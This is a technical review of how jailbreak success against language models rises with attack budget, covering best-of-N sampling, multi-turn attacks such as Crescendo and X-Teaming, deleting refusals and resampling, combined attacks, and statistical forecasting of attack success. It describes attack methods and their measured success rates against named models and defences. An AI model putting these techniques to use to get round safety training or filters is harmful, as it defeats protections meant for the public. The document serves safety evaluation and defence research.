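# Attack budget, backtracking and repeated sampling against multi-turn safety training

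## Attempts, conversations and safety training

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Developers and outside researchers test for jailbreaks by sending a model a list of disguised harmful requests and counting how many it answers. Most of these tests send each request once or a handful of times, but a real attacker has no reason to stop there. After a refusal, the attacker can reword the request, delete the refusal from the conversation, or open a new conversation, and a script can do this thousands of times. A model that looks safe on the first try may look much less safe by the hundredth, depending on its training, how many tries the attacker gets, and what the attacker can change between them.

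### How developers train models to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software running it draws one. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a huge body of text, including its harmful parts. Safety fine-tuning is a later round of training that moves probability away from harmful replies and towards refusals.

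The simplest form of safety training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful prompts with refusals, mix the pairs into ordinary instruction data, which keeps the model useful, and train the model to imitate the replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments, gives the rule of thumb that if about 5% of the mix is refusal pairs, the model often replies safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the objective as a weighted sum of two losses, one for refusing harmful prompts and one for answering benign prompts helpfully, so putting more weight on the first may make the model less helpful.

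Preference training replaces the single example answer with a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two replies and a mark for the better one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes pairs in which a safe reply ranks above an unsafe one for harmful prompts, and an ordinary answer ranks above a needless refusal for safe prompts. Some methods train the model directly on such pairs. The Nemotron recipe instead uses them to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can also come from a fixed rule.

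All of these methods change probabilities. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) describes alignment training as raising the log-odds of safe completions over unsafe ones, meaning the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. A large increase makes a harmful reply very rare, but no finite increase brings its probability to zero.

### Refusal as a probability

The effect of the leftover probability depends partly on temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, the same prompt can get a refusal on one draw and an answer on the next.

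Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's response to the same harmful prompt changes between samples. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label. Even at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% changed label from seed to seed, which Larsen attributes to floating-point noise in the hardware and some inconsistency in the labelling. These figures probably overstate the danger, because a move from refusal to partial compliance counts as a change, and the least stable category by far was requests for copyrighted text, whose harm is debatable.

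Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They put 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small, old model from Meta. In a baseline run, a second language model graded the replies against a written scoring guide and found no successful attacks. They then drew 100 replies to each request at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models locally, and the same grader found at least one success on half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the 50% figure is uncertain. Still, a single refusal from this model was evidently poor evidence that it would refuse again.

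An attack's success can also depend on chance. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that tries the same request many times, each with random changes such as odd capitalisation, and keeps any success. When they sent successful text prompts again at temperature 1, the prompts produced harmful replies only about 30% of the time on average. Most of the prompts the attack found therefore had a better chance of working but did not work reliably.

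### Single-turn attacks, multi-turn attacks and judges

A single-turn attack puts the whole harmful request in one prompt, while a multi-turn attack spreads it over a conversation. Multi-turn attacks work because each of the model's replies depends on the whole conversation so far, including the newest message. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which early turns establish a harmless-looking context and the model may already have accepted part of the framing by the time the harmful aim becomes explicit. Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, opens with a general question and then moves in small steps, with each message building on the model's previous replies. Any one message may look innocent, so a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to flag.

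Multi-turn attacks used to need skilled people. *M2S* (2025) cites work in which human attackers succeeded on over 70% of requests through conversation, against defences that had held automated single-turn attacks to single-digit success rates, and notes how much expert labour this took. A second language model can now write the attacker's messages, which removes much of that labour.

A judge decides whether a reply counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a trained classifier or a language model with a scoring guide. In automated attacks, the judge's score after each turn often also determines whether the attacking program carries on, tries again or stops.

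Many of the measurements use the same list of requests, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, in seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation. Work on repeated attempts often uses a subset of 159 direct requests, which leaves out the copyright items and those that depend on a supplied document. To save computation, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the target model always picks its most likely next token. Under that assumption, the same prompt always gets the same response, so there is no point in sending it twice.

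### From one attempt to N

An attempt is one complete try at getting a harmful answer. It may be a single prompt and reply or a whole conversation, so a study has to specify which. The attack success rate at one attempt, ASR@1, is the expected share of harmful requests on which one attempt succeeds. ASR@N is the share on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) define both in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* and write θ for the probability that one attempt at a given request succeeds. This probability depends on the model, the attacker and the judge, and it varies from request to request, with ASR@1 as its average across requests.

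Take one request with θ = 1%. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself N times, so in general

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − θ)^N.

If θ, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, stays at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% over ten attempts, 63% over a hundred, and 95% over three hundred.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that this formula may not hold for adaptive attacks or for sets of requests that differ in difficulty. In an adaptive attack, the attacker reads each refusal and rewrites the prompt accordingly, so θ changes between attempts. To see the effect of varying difficulty, suppose ASR@1 is 1%. ASR@100 is 63% if every request has θ = 1%, but only 1% if one request in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. A single-attempt score therefore does not determine the hundred-attempt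 score, yet most safety evaluations report something close to the single-attempt score.

### The parts of an attack budget

"N attempts" doesn't describe an attack on a conversation in enough detail, because an attacker can put effort into the search in several ways. The attack budget is the full set of limits on that search. The kinds of effort it limits differ in which of the target model's earlier refusals stay in its context.

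| Part of the budget | What it limits | Does the model see earlier refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Messages in one conversation | Yes, unless the attacker deletes them |
| Retries per turn | New tries at the same point in a conversation | No, if the attacker deletes the refused exchange first |
| Restarts | New conversations with an empty history | No |
| Plans | Different outlines for a conversation | No, if each plan opens a new conversation |
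| Completions per prompt | Replies drawn from the same prompt and history | Not those in the other draws |

Backtracking means deleting a refused turn and trying another message in its place. It is easy when using a model through a program because, as Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, the client supplies the list of past messages. An attacker can therefore leave the refused exchange off the list while keeping a private record of what went wrong. Russinovich and colleagues did the same in ordinary chat products by editing the refused message and resubmitting it, or by starting a new session where the product had no editing feature. *PsychoPass* (2026) describes attack runs with a standard testing toolkit that allowed two backtracks per attack and left the discarded branches out of the saved conversation, so a reader would not see the deleted refusals.

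*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of cooperating attack models that automatically follow plans. Each plan sets a persona, a context, an overall approach and a turn-by-turn route from neutral topics to the target request. The standard configuration allowed 10 plans per request, 7 turns per conversation and 4 retries per turn. A larger one allowed 50 plans, 10 turns and 5 retries. If the first attempt at each turn and every retry each use one call to the target model, the maximum rises from 350 calls per request to 3,000. Most successes came far sooner, after about four turns, but the maximum limits how long the attack can continue on requests that the target model keeps refusing.

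Published figures are hard to compare because papers count attempts differently. Hughes and colleagues use N for the number of single prompts, each with one reply. Novikova and colleagues use ASR@5 for five independent runs of up to 20 calls each, counting backtracks as calls, so five attempts can involve 100 calls. Biroli reports ASR@(N, M), where N is the number of variations of a prompt and M is the number of completions for each variation.

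An attack's budget can matter as much as its method. Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks on GPT-5 twice, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model, then with at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while that of Crescendo, which relies less on starting over, stayed at about 24%.

### What training might change

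Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on multi-turn attack dialogues paired with safe replies, producing a "multi-turn-trained model". The attack success rate against it at a fixed budget drops, perhaps by a lot. That drop is compatible with two quite different effects on an attacker with a larger budget.

Training may have divided every θ by roughly the same factor. When θ is small, the chance that N independent attempts all fail is close to e^(−θN), which depends only on the product of θ and N. If θ falls from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts instead of 100 to reach the same 63% chance of success. If θ falls tenfold on every request in a set, however unequal the requests are, the curve of success against budget shifts right by a factor of ten and keeps its shape on a logarithmic budget axis. Training produces very nearly this pure change of level if it raises the log-odds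 of a safe reply by the same amount on every request.

Alternatively, training may change how success grows with the budget. It might cut θ a thousandfold on some requests and barely change it on others, which would change the curve's shape. Measured curves often resemble a power law, in which the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is roughly a constant times N^(−α). Feng and colleagues show that the exponent α sets the speed of growth, while a separate constant sets the level. To bring the unbroken share down from 50% to 5%, an attacker must multiply the number of attempts by about 316 if α = 0.4, and by 100,000 if α = 0.2. Dividing every θ by ten would not change either multiplier.

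Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that one had a lower success rate at one attempt, but its rate rose faster and was higher than the other's by the fifteenth. The same could happen with defences, so a model that looks safer than another at one attempt could break more often at a thousand.

The central question is whether safety training, especially multi-turn training, lowers every θ by a similar factor, which a larger budget undoes, or changes how success grows with the budget. The answer may also depend on which part of the budget increases. A model might keep refusing for the rest of a conversation once its own refusal is in the context, but do no better than before training against an attacker who deletes the refusal or starts again.

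## Best-of-N sampling and its measured success curves

Best-of-N sampling is the easiest repeated attack to measure because its budget is a single number, N. The attacker sends one harmful request N times with small random changes, each time in a new conversation, without planning multiple turns or deleting refusals. Hughes and colleagues tested this attack with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and much of the later work on how jailbreak success grows with repeated attempts builds on their curves.

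### The procedure

In each attempt of the attack, a script randomly alters the text of the request by shuffling letters inside words, switching capitals and changing an occasional character, while keeping it readable to a person. The script sends the altered text to the target model and samples one reply. GPT-4o, using HarmBench's grading instructions, then judges whether the reply is harmful. If it is, the script keeps the reply and stops. Otherwise, it starts again from the original request, making at most N attempts.

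Best-of-N sampling does not adjust its attempts after a refusal. Every attempt at a given request comes from the same distribution, so the probability that a single attempt succeeds, θ, stays fixed, and the probability that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. Here θ is an average over the script's random changes and the model's random sampling of replies.

Hughes and colleagues ran the loop on 159 direct requests from HarmBench against eight language models at temperature 1. They read every reply that the judge flagged and counted it as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. Because repeating the whole experiment many times would have cost too much, they ran it once, reshuffled the recorded attempts 100 times and averaged the results. Their curves therefore show the expected success of an attacker with N attempts.

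The targets were 2024 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests, or one in 159, when asked each once in its original wording. Best-of-N sampling got it to answer 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. The figures for GPT-4o were 50% and 89%. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the plain requests and about half of them after 10,000 attempts. The first 100 attempts produced 53% to 71% of all the jailbreaks on the Claude and GPT models, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

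The attack also works when the request is sent as an image with random fonts and colours, or as a recording with random changes of speed, pitch and background noise. Images were less effective than text, succeeding on 56% of the requests after 7,200 attempts on GPT-4o, compared with 87% for text.

### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues fitted each curve with the formula

−log(ASR) = a N^(−b),

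where ASR is a fraction between 0 and 1 and the logarithm is the natural one. The left side is zero when the attack has broken every request, and it grows as the success rate falls. Plotted on logarithmic axes against N, the formula gives a straight line with slope −b.

The constant a is the value of −log(ASR) at N = 1 and sets the height of the line, so a large a means little success at the start. The constant b sets how fast success grows, since ten times as many attempts multiply −log(ASR) by 10^(−b). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two published success rates of 41% and 78% correspond to −log(ASR) values of 0.89 and 0.25. The line through those points has b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2, and gives an ASR of 62% at 1,000 attempts.

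In this formula, a change in level alone affects a but not b. Hughes and colleagues report that b was similar for many of their models while a varied a lot, which suggests that these models differed more in level than in growth. "Similar" is loose, though, since the two published points for GPT-4o give b ≈ 0.39, compared with 0.28 for Sonnet. Halving −log(ASR) therefore takes 6 times as many attempts on GPT-4o and 12 times as many on Sonnet.

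This b also differs from α, the exponent of a power law for the share of unbroken requests. The two agree only on the upper part of a curve, where most requests have been broken and −log(ASR) nearly equals the unbroken share. At a success rate of 89%, −log(ASR) is 0.117 and the unbroken share is 0.110, but at 41% they are 0.89 and 0.59.

To test the formula, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text. For pictures and audio, where they predicted the rate at 7,200 attempts, the average errors were 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final attack success rates. GPT-4o's curve bends slightly away from the straight line in the attacker's favour. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten, which the researchers attribute to false positives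 that stopped some runs early.

A forecast over one factor of ten is a fairly easy test. Biroli fitted a power law to the first 100 attempts on two small models, then ran 10,000. The power law's forecast was far off, and Biroli disputes that the exponent is constant.

### Repeated attempts on newer models

Hughes and colleagues also tried the attack on early reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In a comment on their work, they report that it succeeded against o1-mini on 69.2% of requests within 3,000 attempts, compared with about 90% for GPT-4o-mini. The version they published in 2025 also reports that the attack works on o1.

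*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison for later models. It gave each of eleven attacks the same number of calls to the target model, which ran at temperature 0. With 20 attempts per request, best-of-N sampling succeeded on 7% of 100 harmful requests for GPT-5, 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b did much worse, at 33% and 36%. The lines through the published 2024 points put Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o at roughly 25% to 28% after 20 attempts, so the newer closed models seem harder to break this way, although the requests, judge and temperature all differ. The tests on the newer models stopped at 20 attempts, and the success rate may still be low at that point even if it rises steeply with more attempts.

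A second experiment in *Fair ASR* allowed up to 100 attempts per request, using 200 HarmBench requests and a different judge. Best-of-N sampling succeeded on 92% of the requests for gpt-oss-20b, 71% for gpt-oss-120b and 54.5% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o rate is close to the 50% that Hughes and colleagues found with the same number of attempts. Because the requests and the judge differed from those in the 20-attempt experiment, the two sets of results do not form a single success curve.

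The same experiment compared best-of-N sampling with TAP, an attack in which a second language model writes prompts, scores the replies and develops the most promising branches. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had the higher success rate after five calls, at 60.5% compared with 43.5% for best-of-N. After 100 calls, best-of-N had the higher rate, at 96.0% compared with 91.5%, although it used no attacking model.

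Simple disguises succeed much less often on some 2026 models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, to 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models voted that it was one. The disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Together, the six broke at most 1.0% and 0.2% of the requests, which assumes that every success was on a different request. TAP, which adapts to the model's replies, broke 8.5% and 5.0%. Six fixed disguises are a very small sample compared with 10,000 random variations, so these results don't show how the success rate would grow over many more attempts.

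*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the attacker the harder task of finding one reusable technique that works on over 75% of requests in some area of misuse. Automated search found many such techniques for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Best-of-N sampling doesn't need a reusable technique because it can find a different prompt that happens to work for each request.

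Developers have published more about repeated attempts at a related attack, prompt injection. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model processes for someone else, such as a web page, so that the model will follow them. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

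| Target | One attempt | More attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% at 200 | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | Schneier |

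The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. They show that success rates still rise with the number of attempts on models released after 2024, and that the setting can matter as much as the model. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. The measured rate was 63%, as one would expect if some attacks or situations are much easier than others.

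### Where the variation comes from

Hughes and colleagues tested the two sources of randomness in their method by removing them one at a time. First they dropped the random changes to the prompt and drew 500 replies to each request in its original wording. At 500 attempts, best-of-N sampling had success rates of 24% to 68% on the three leading text models of the time, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for plain resampling. Then they restored the changes and set the temperature to 0, so that nearly all the variation came from the prompt. This lowered the final success rate for text by between 0.7 percentage points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). With both sources removed, the success rate after 500 attempts was little higher than after one.

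Most of the gain in these experiments therefore came from changing the prompt. Changing it helps because some variations are more likely to work than others. Suppose that half of all variations of a request work 20% of the time and the other half never work. An attacker who picks one variation and draws ten replies to it succeeds 45% of the time, because half of the time the chosen variation never works. An attacker who draws one reply to each of ten variations succeeds 65% of the time. Biroli proves that, for the same number of replies, fresh variations always do at least as well as repeated draws from one, and that the gap widens as the variations' chances of success become more unequal. This comparison assumes that every reply takes the same resources. If the attacker runs the model and can reuse the computation from processing a prompt, a few draws per variation may be more efficient.

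Biroli also found direct evidence that some variations of a request are more likely to succeed than others. In one small open model, he added random noise to the numbers that represent the words of a request and measured how often each noisy version succeeded. A linear predictor based on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt accounted for 69% of the variance in the logarithm of these success rates among versions of the same request. The predictor did not use the replies, which means that much of the variation in success was already determined before the model began to reply.

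Biroli models the obstacle to a harmful reply as the sum of two parts, one from the request and one from the variation, and only the second shrinks as the temperature rises. With both parts fitted at temperature 1, this model predicted success at four other temperatures with 3.7 to 7.5 times less error than a model in which temperature affects both parts.

Most successful prompts fail when the attacker resends them because success depends so heavily on luck. In tests by Hughes and colleagues, resending successful prompts produced harmful replies about 20% of the time across text, images and audio. For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, prompts tended to succeed either almost every time or almost never. The researchers found no clear link between the random changes that worked and the content of the request, and the target models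 could not describe how successful prompts differed from failed ones.

The requests' order of difficulty, measured by the number of attempts needed, was much more consistent across models, with rank correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs.

### When N draws are not N attempts

A best-of-N result means little if the N attempts are all the same. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this fault in their own work. They were testing a published attack that rewrites the request as code for the model to complete. The attack always turns a given request into the same prompt, and their target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so a hundred draws repeated a single attempt, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware. Nobody could have spotted the fault by reading the replies, because each one was genuine, and the usual ASR@N calculation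 still produced a number.

They fixed the experiment by raising the temperature to 1 and rerunning everything. As a check, they also propose counting the distinct replies to each request, taking the median and dividing it by N. This ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the repaired experiments. A low value is a reason to investigate but does not prove a fault, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same stock refusal each time.

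The repaired experiments then separated the form of the request from the variety of the prompts, both of which an attacker can change. On Llama-3.1-8B, the team made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests, with and without a defence. One defence, SAGE, wraps the request in an instruction for the target model to assess it for harm before answering. The other, LlamaGuard-3, is a separate classifier that screens the request. The table gives the number of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

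| Form of the request | Prompt across attempts | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Fixed | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random character changes | Varied | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | Varied | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Code | Fixed | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Code | Varied | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Without a defence, random character changes again broke more requests than plain resampling, 89 compared with 52. SAGE almost stopped the character changes from working, but it failed against requests written as code. With a fixed prompt, switching from the original wording to code raised the number of broken requests from 7 to 67. Varying the code prompt as well raised it to 74, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. With LlamaGuard-3, varying the prompt mattered more than switching to code. Varying the code prompt raised the number from 13 to 57, while putting paraphrases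 into code raised it only from 52 to 57.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to where each defence makes its decision. A classifier such as LlamaGuard-3 always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so an attacker gets only one chance per prompt and needs a hundred different prompts to get up to a hundred chances. The changes must also affect something the classifier responds to, which may be why paraphrases passed so much more often than misspellings. Under SAGE, the target model writes its safety assessment and its answer in a single reply, so each new sample includes a new assessment and an attacker can resample until the assessment is wrong.

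Tests at a lower temperature support this explanation. In a separate round of tests on the same model, with a corrected version of the code form, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the number of requests broken under SAGE from 59 to 16. Without a defence, the number fell only from 96 to 83. With a defence that puts a similar question to a separate model, which always runs at temperature 0, it fell from 21 to 13. The team saw the same contrast on two other small models, but on a 70-billion-parameter model the difference between the two defences was within the margin of error.

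The results also show that a defense can stop more individual attempts than another and still lose more requests to repeated sampling. On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and LlamaGuard-3 stopped 95.6%, but after 100 attempts per request, the attacker had broken 12 requests under SAGE and 10 under LlamaGuard-3. SAGE let through roughly 20 attempts in 10,000, spread over the 12 requests. LlamaGuard-3 let through more than 400, but they were concentrated on 10 requests, and repeated successes on the same request don't help an attacker who needs only one.

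### Combining attacks

Best-of-N sampling can be combined with any attack that raises the chance of success per attempt. Hughes and colleagues combined it with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the start of the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, many-shot jailbreaking alone succeeded on 6.3% of requests. Best-of-N sampling alone took about 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate, and the combination reached the same rate in 274, about 22 times fewer.

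Combining attacks can also defeat a defence that withstands each one alone. Under SAGE on Llama-3.1-8B, the code form succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, and a hundred random character variations succeeded on 3% of requests. A hundred draws with the code form succeeded on 67%. Many of these successes were mild, and the figure fell to 24% when Zhang, Liu and colleagues counted only replies with operationally useful details.

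The effect extends to larger and newer models. He and colleagues built a combined attack that uses a second language model to reword the request, then adds random character changes and a code-like frame. Within 20 calls, it succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 7% for best-of-N sampling alone. Without the random changes, it succeeded on 63%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, the full combination succeeded on 46% of requests, and removing the code-like frame raised this to 57%.

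An attacker can also need fewer attempts by guiding the random changes. In *Babel* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacking program adjusts how heavily it disguises a request based on the target's earlier replies. It succeeded on 83% of requests against GPT-4o, with an average of about 40 queries.

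## Why success keeps rising with more attempts

The measured success curves rise much more slowly than the curve for independent attempts at a single request should. Even if each attempt's chance of success, θ, is only 1%, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is about 0.004%. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than a third of the requests that failed on all of the first 100 attempts also failed on all 10,000.

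*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap. The success rate is an average over requests that differ in θ, and after many attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest requests.

### Unequal difficulty

Schaeffer and colleagues plotted Hughes and colleagues' data separately for each of 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, −log(ASR) fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if attempts are independent. The power law appeared only in the average across requests. They found the same pattern without an attacker, when small language models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems.

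An invented list of requests shows how this can happen. Half of the requests have θ = 10%, a quarter have θ = 1%, an eighth have θ = 0.1%, and so on. The share still unbroken is 65% after 10 attempts, 33% after 100, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks most of one group but few of the harder requests, so the unbroken share halves each time. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.30, even though each request's chance of staying unbroken falls exponentially.

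More generally, N attempts break nearly all requests whose θ is well above 1/N and hardly any whose θ is well below it. The share of requests left unbroken is therefore close to the share with θ below about 1/N. At large N, the curve's shape depends only on how many requests have θ close to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of θ across requests near zero is a constant times θ^(b−1), then −log(ASR) falls as N^(−b) for large N. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b requires this kind of density. If θ is spread evenly near zero, b is 1, and ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share to a tenth. If more requests have θ concentrated near zero, b is smaller and the unbroken share falls more slowly. If every request has a θ at or above some positive minimum, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially instead of following a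 power law.

Llama 3 8B fits the last case. Schaeffer and colleagues classify its curve as steeper than any power law, whereas Hughes and colleagues reported a different irregularity, a flattening. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in average success.

Schaeffer and colleagues can only conjecture why θ is distributed this way. They suggest that people who build benchmarks choose items with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to pursue and publish a tidy power law than an untidy curve. If they are right, the exponent depends on the list of requests as well as the model. Adding a batch of very hard requests could then make success grow more slowly on every model tested, without any change to the models.

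### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues assume a particular distribution for θ, which turns this explanation into a formula. They use the Beta distribution, whose density between 0 and 1 is proportional to

θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1).

A small α puts many requests at θ near zero, and a large β makes high values of θ rare. The mean of θ is α/(α + β), which is ASR@1.

A request with a known θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. The unbroken share is the average of this quantity over the distribution:

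1 − ASR@N = (1 / B(α, β)) ∫ (1 − θ)^N θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) dθ,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The two powers of (1 − θ) combine into (1 − θ)^(β+N−1). The integral then has the same form as the one that defines B(α, β), with β + N in place of β, so

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)].

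Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), which leaves

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α).

The exponent is α, and the remaining bracket sets the level.

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, ASR@1 is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, and the bracketed factor is 1.69. At 100 attempts, N^(−α) is 0.158, so 27% of the requests are unbroken and the success rate is 73%. At 1,000 attempts, the success rate is 89%. With α = 0.2 and β = 2, ASR@1 is also about 9%, but the success rate at 1,000 attempts is only 72%. The table also includes a third list, in which every request has the same θ.

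| Attempts | Every θ = 9.1% | α = 0.4, β = 4 | α = 0.2, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 56% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89% | 72% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 83% |

The Beta columns use the exact formula for 1 and 10 attempts and the approximation for 100 or more. At 10 attempts, the approximation would give 33% in the first Beta column instead of the exact 41%. Feng and colleagues correct it by replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 41%.

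A smaller α means the success rate grows more slowly. To reach a 95% success rate, the attacker needs about 6,600 attempts per request with α = 0.4 and β = 4, and about 5.2 million with α = 0.2 and β = 2. Feng and colleagues' formula contradicts their remark that a small α makes the required budget modest.

Scaling every θ by the same factor changes the bracket but not the exponent. In the first Beta example, dividing every θ by ten multiplies the bracket by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, and lowers the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 89% to 73%. The exponent changes only if the number of requests with θ near zero changes relative to the rest.

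### Forecasting from a small sample

Feng and colleagues built a forecasting method, SABER, on this formula. A tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. The most accurate version in most of their tests then starts from the measured success rate at n attempts and uses only the fitted α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

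If all 100 attempts fail on 27% of the requests and α is 0.4, increasing to 1,000 attempts should multiply that share by 0.40, leaving about 11%.

They compared SABER with a simpler method that estimates θ for each request as its observed success rate and puts the estimate into 1 − (1 − θ)^N. The simpler method gives requests that never broke during the test a θ of exactly zero, so it predicts that they will never break, although many would break with more attempts. SABER instead uses the pattern across all the requests to estimate how many of the unbroken ones have a small but positive θ.

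The comparison used 159 HarmBench requests and covered all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. SABER's largest error was about 6 points, on random character changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where it predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

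The method also worked with less data. In one combination, ten attempts per request were enough to predict the success rate at 50 attempts to within 0.25 points, while the simpler method was off by almost 23 points. Cutting the list from 159 requests to 80 raised the typical error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9. The formula can also predict how many attempts it will take to reach a given success rate. For a 95% success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, SABER predicted 466 attempts with character changes (the true number was 484) and 382 with the Jailbreak-R1 attack (the true number was 320).

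SABER was useful partly because the ranking of attacks changed with the budget. On GPT-4.1-mini, the early leader was ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that attackers append to a request to make the target more likely to comply. Random character changes later overtook it, breaking 92.6% of the requests by 1,000 attempts, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. ADV-LLM had the higher average θ but left more requests with a θ close to zero, which a test with one attempt per request cannot detect.

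### Requests that may never break

A Beta distribution lets θ be arbitrarily close to zero but never exactly zero, so under this model an attacker with enough attempts breaks every request. In real systems, some requests may be impossible for a particular attack to break, for instance because a fixed filter catches every version of them. Feng and colleagues allow for this by setting θ = 0 for a share π of requests. The success rate then levels off at 1 − π instead of rising to 100%.

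Zhang and colleagues needed this extension to project their curves beyond 100 attempts per request, where their experiments with SAGE and LlamaGuard-3 stopped. Nearly every attempt succeeded on some requests, few succeeded on others, and a large share of requests never broke. A single Beta distribution could not represent this mixture, so they added a group with θ = 0 and fitted a Beta distribution to the rest. They report that the method still failed because of the assumed distribution. Feng and colleagues tested their attacks without an added defence, so their small errors may not carry over to a defended model.

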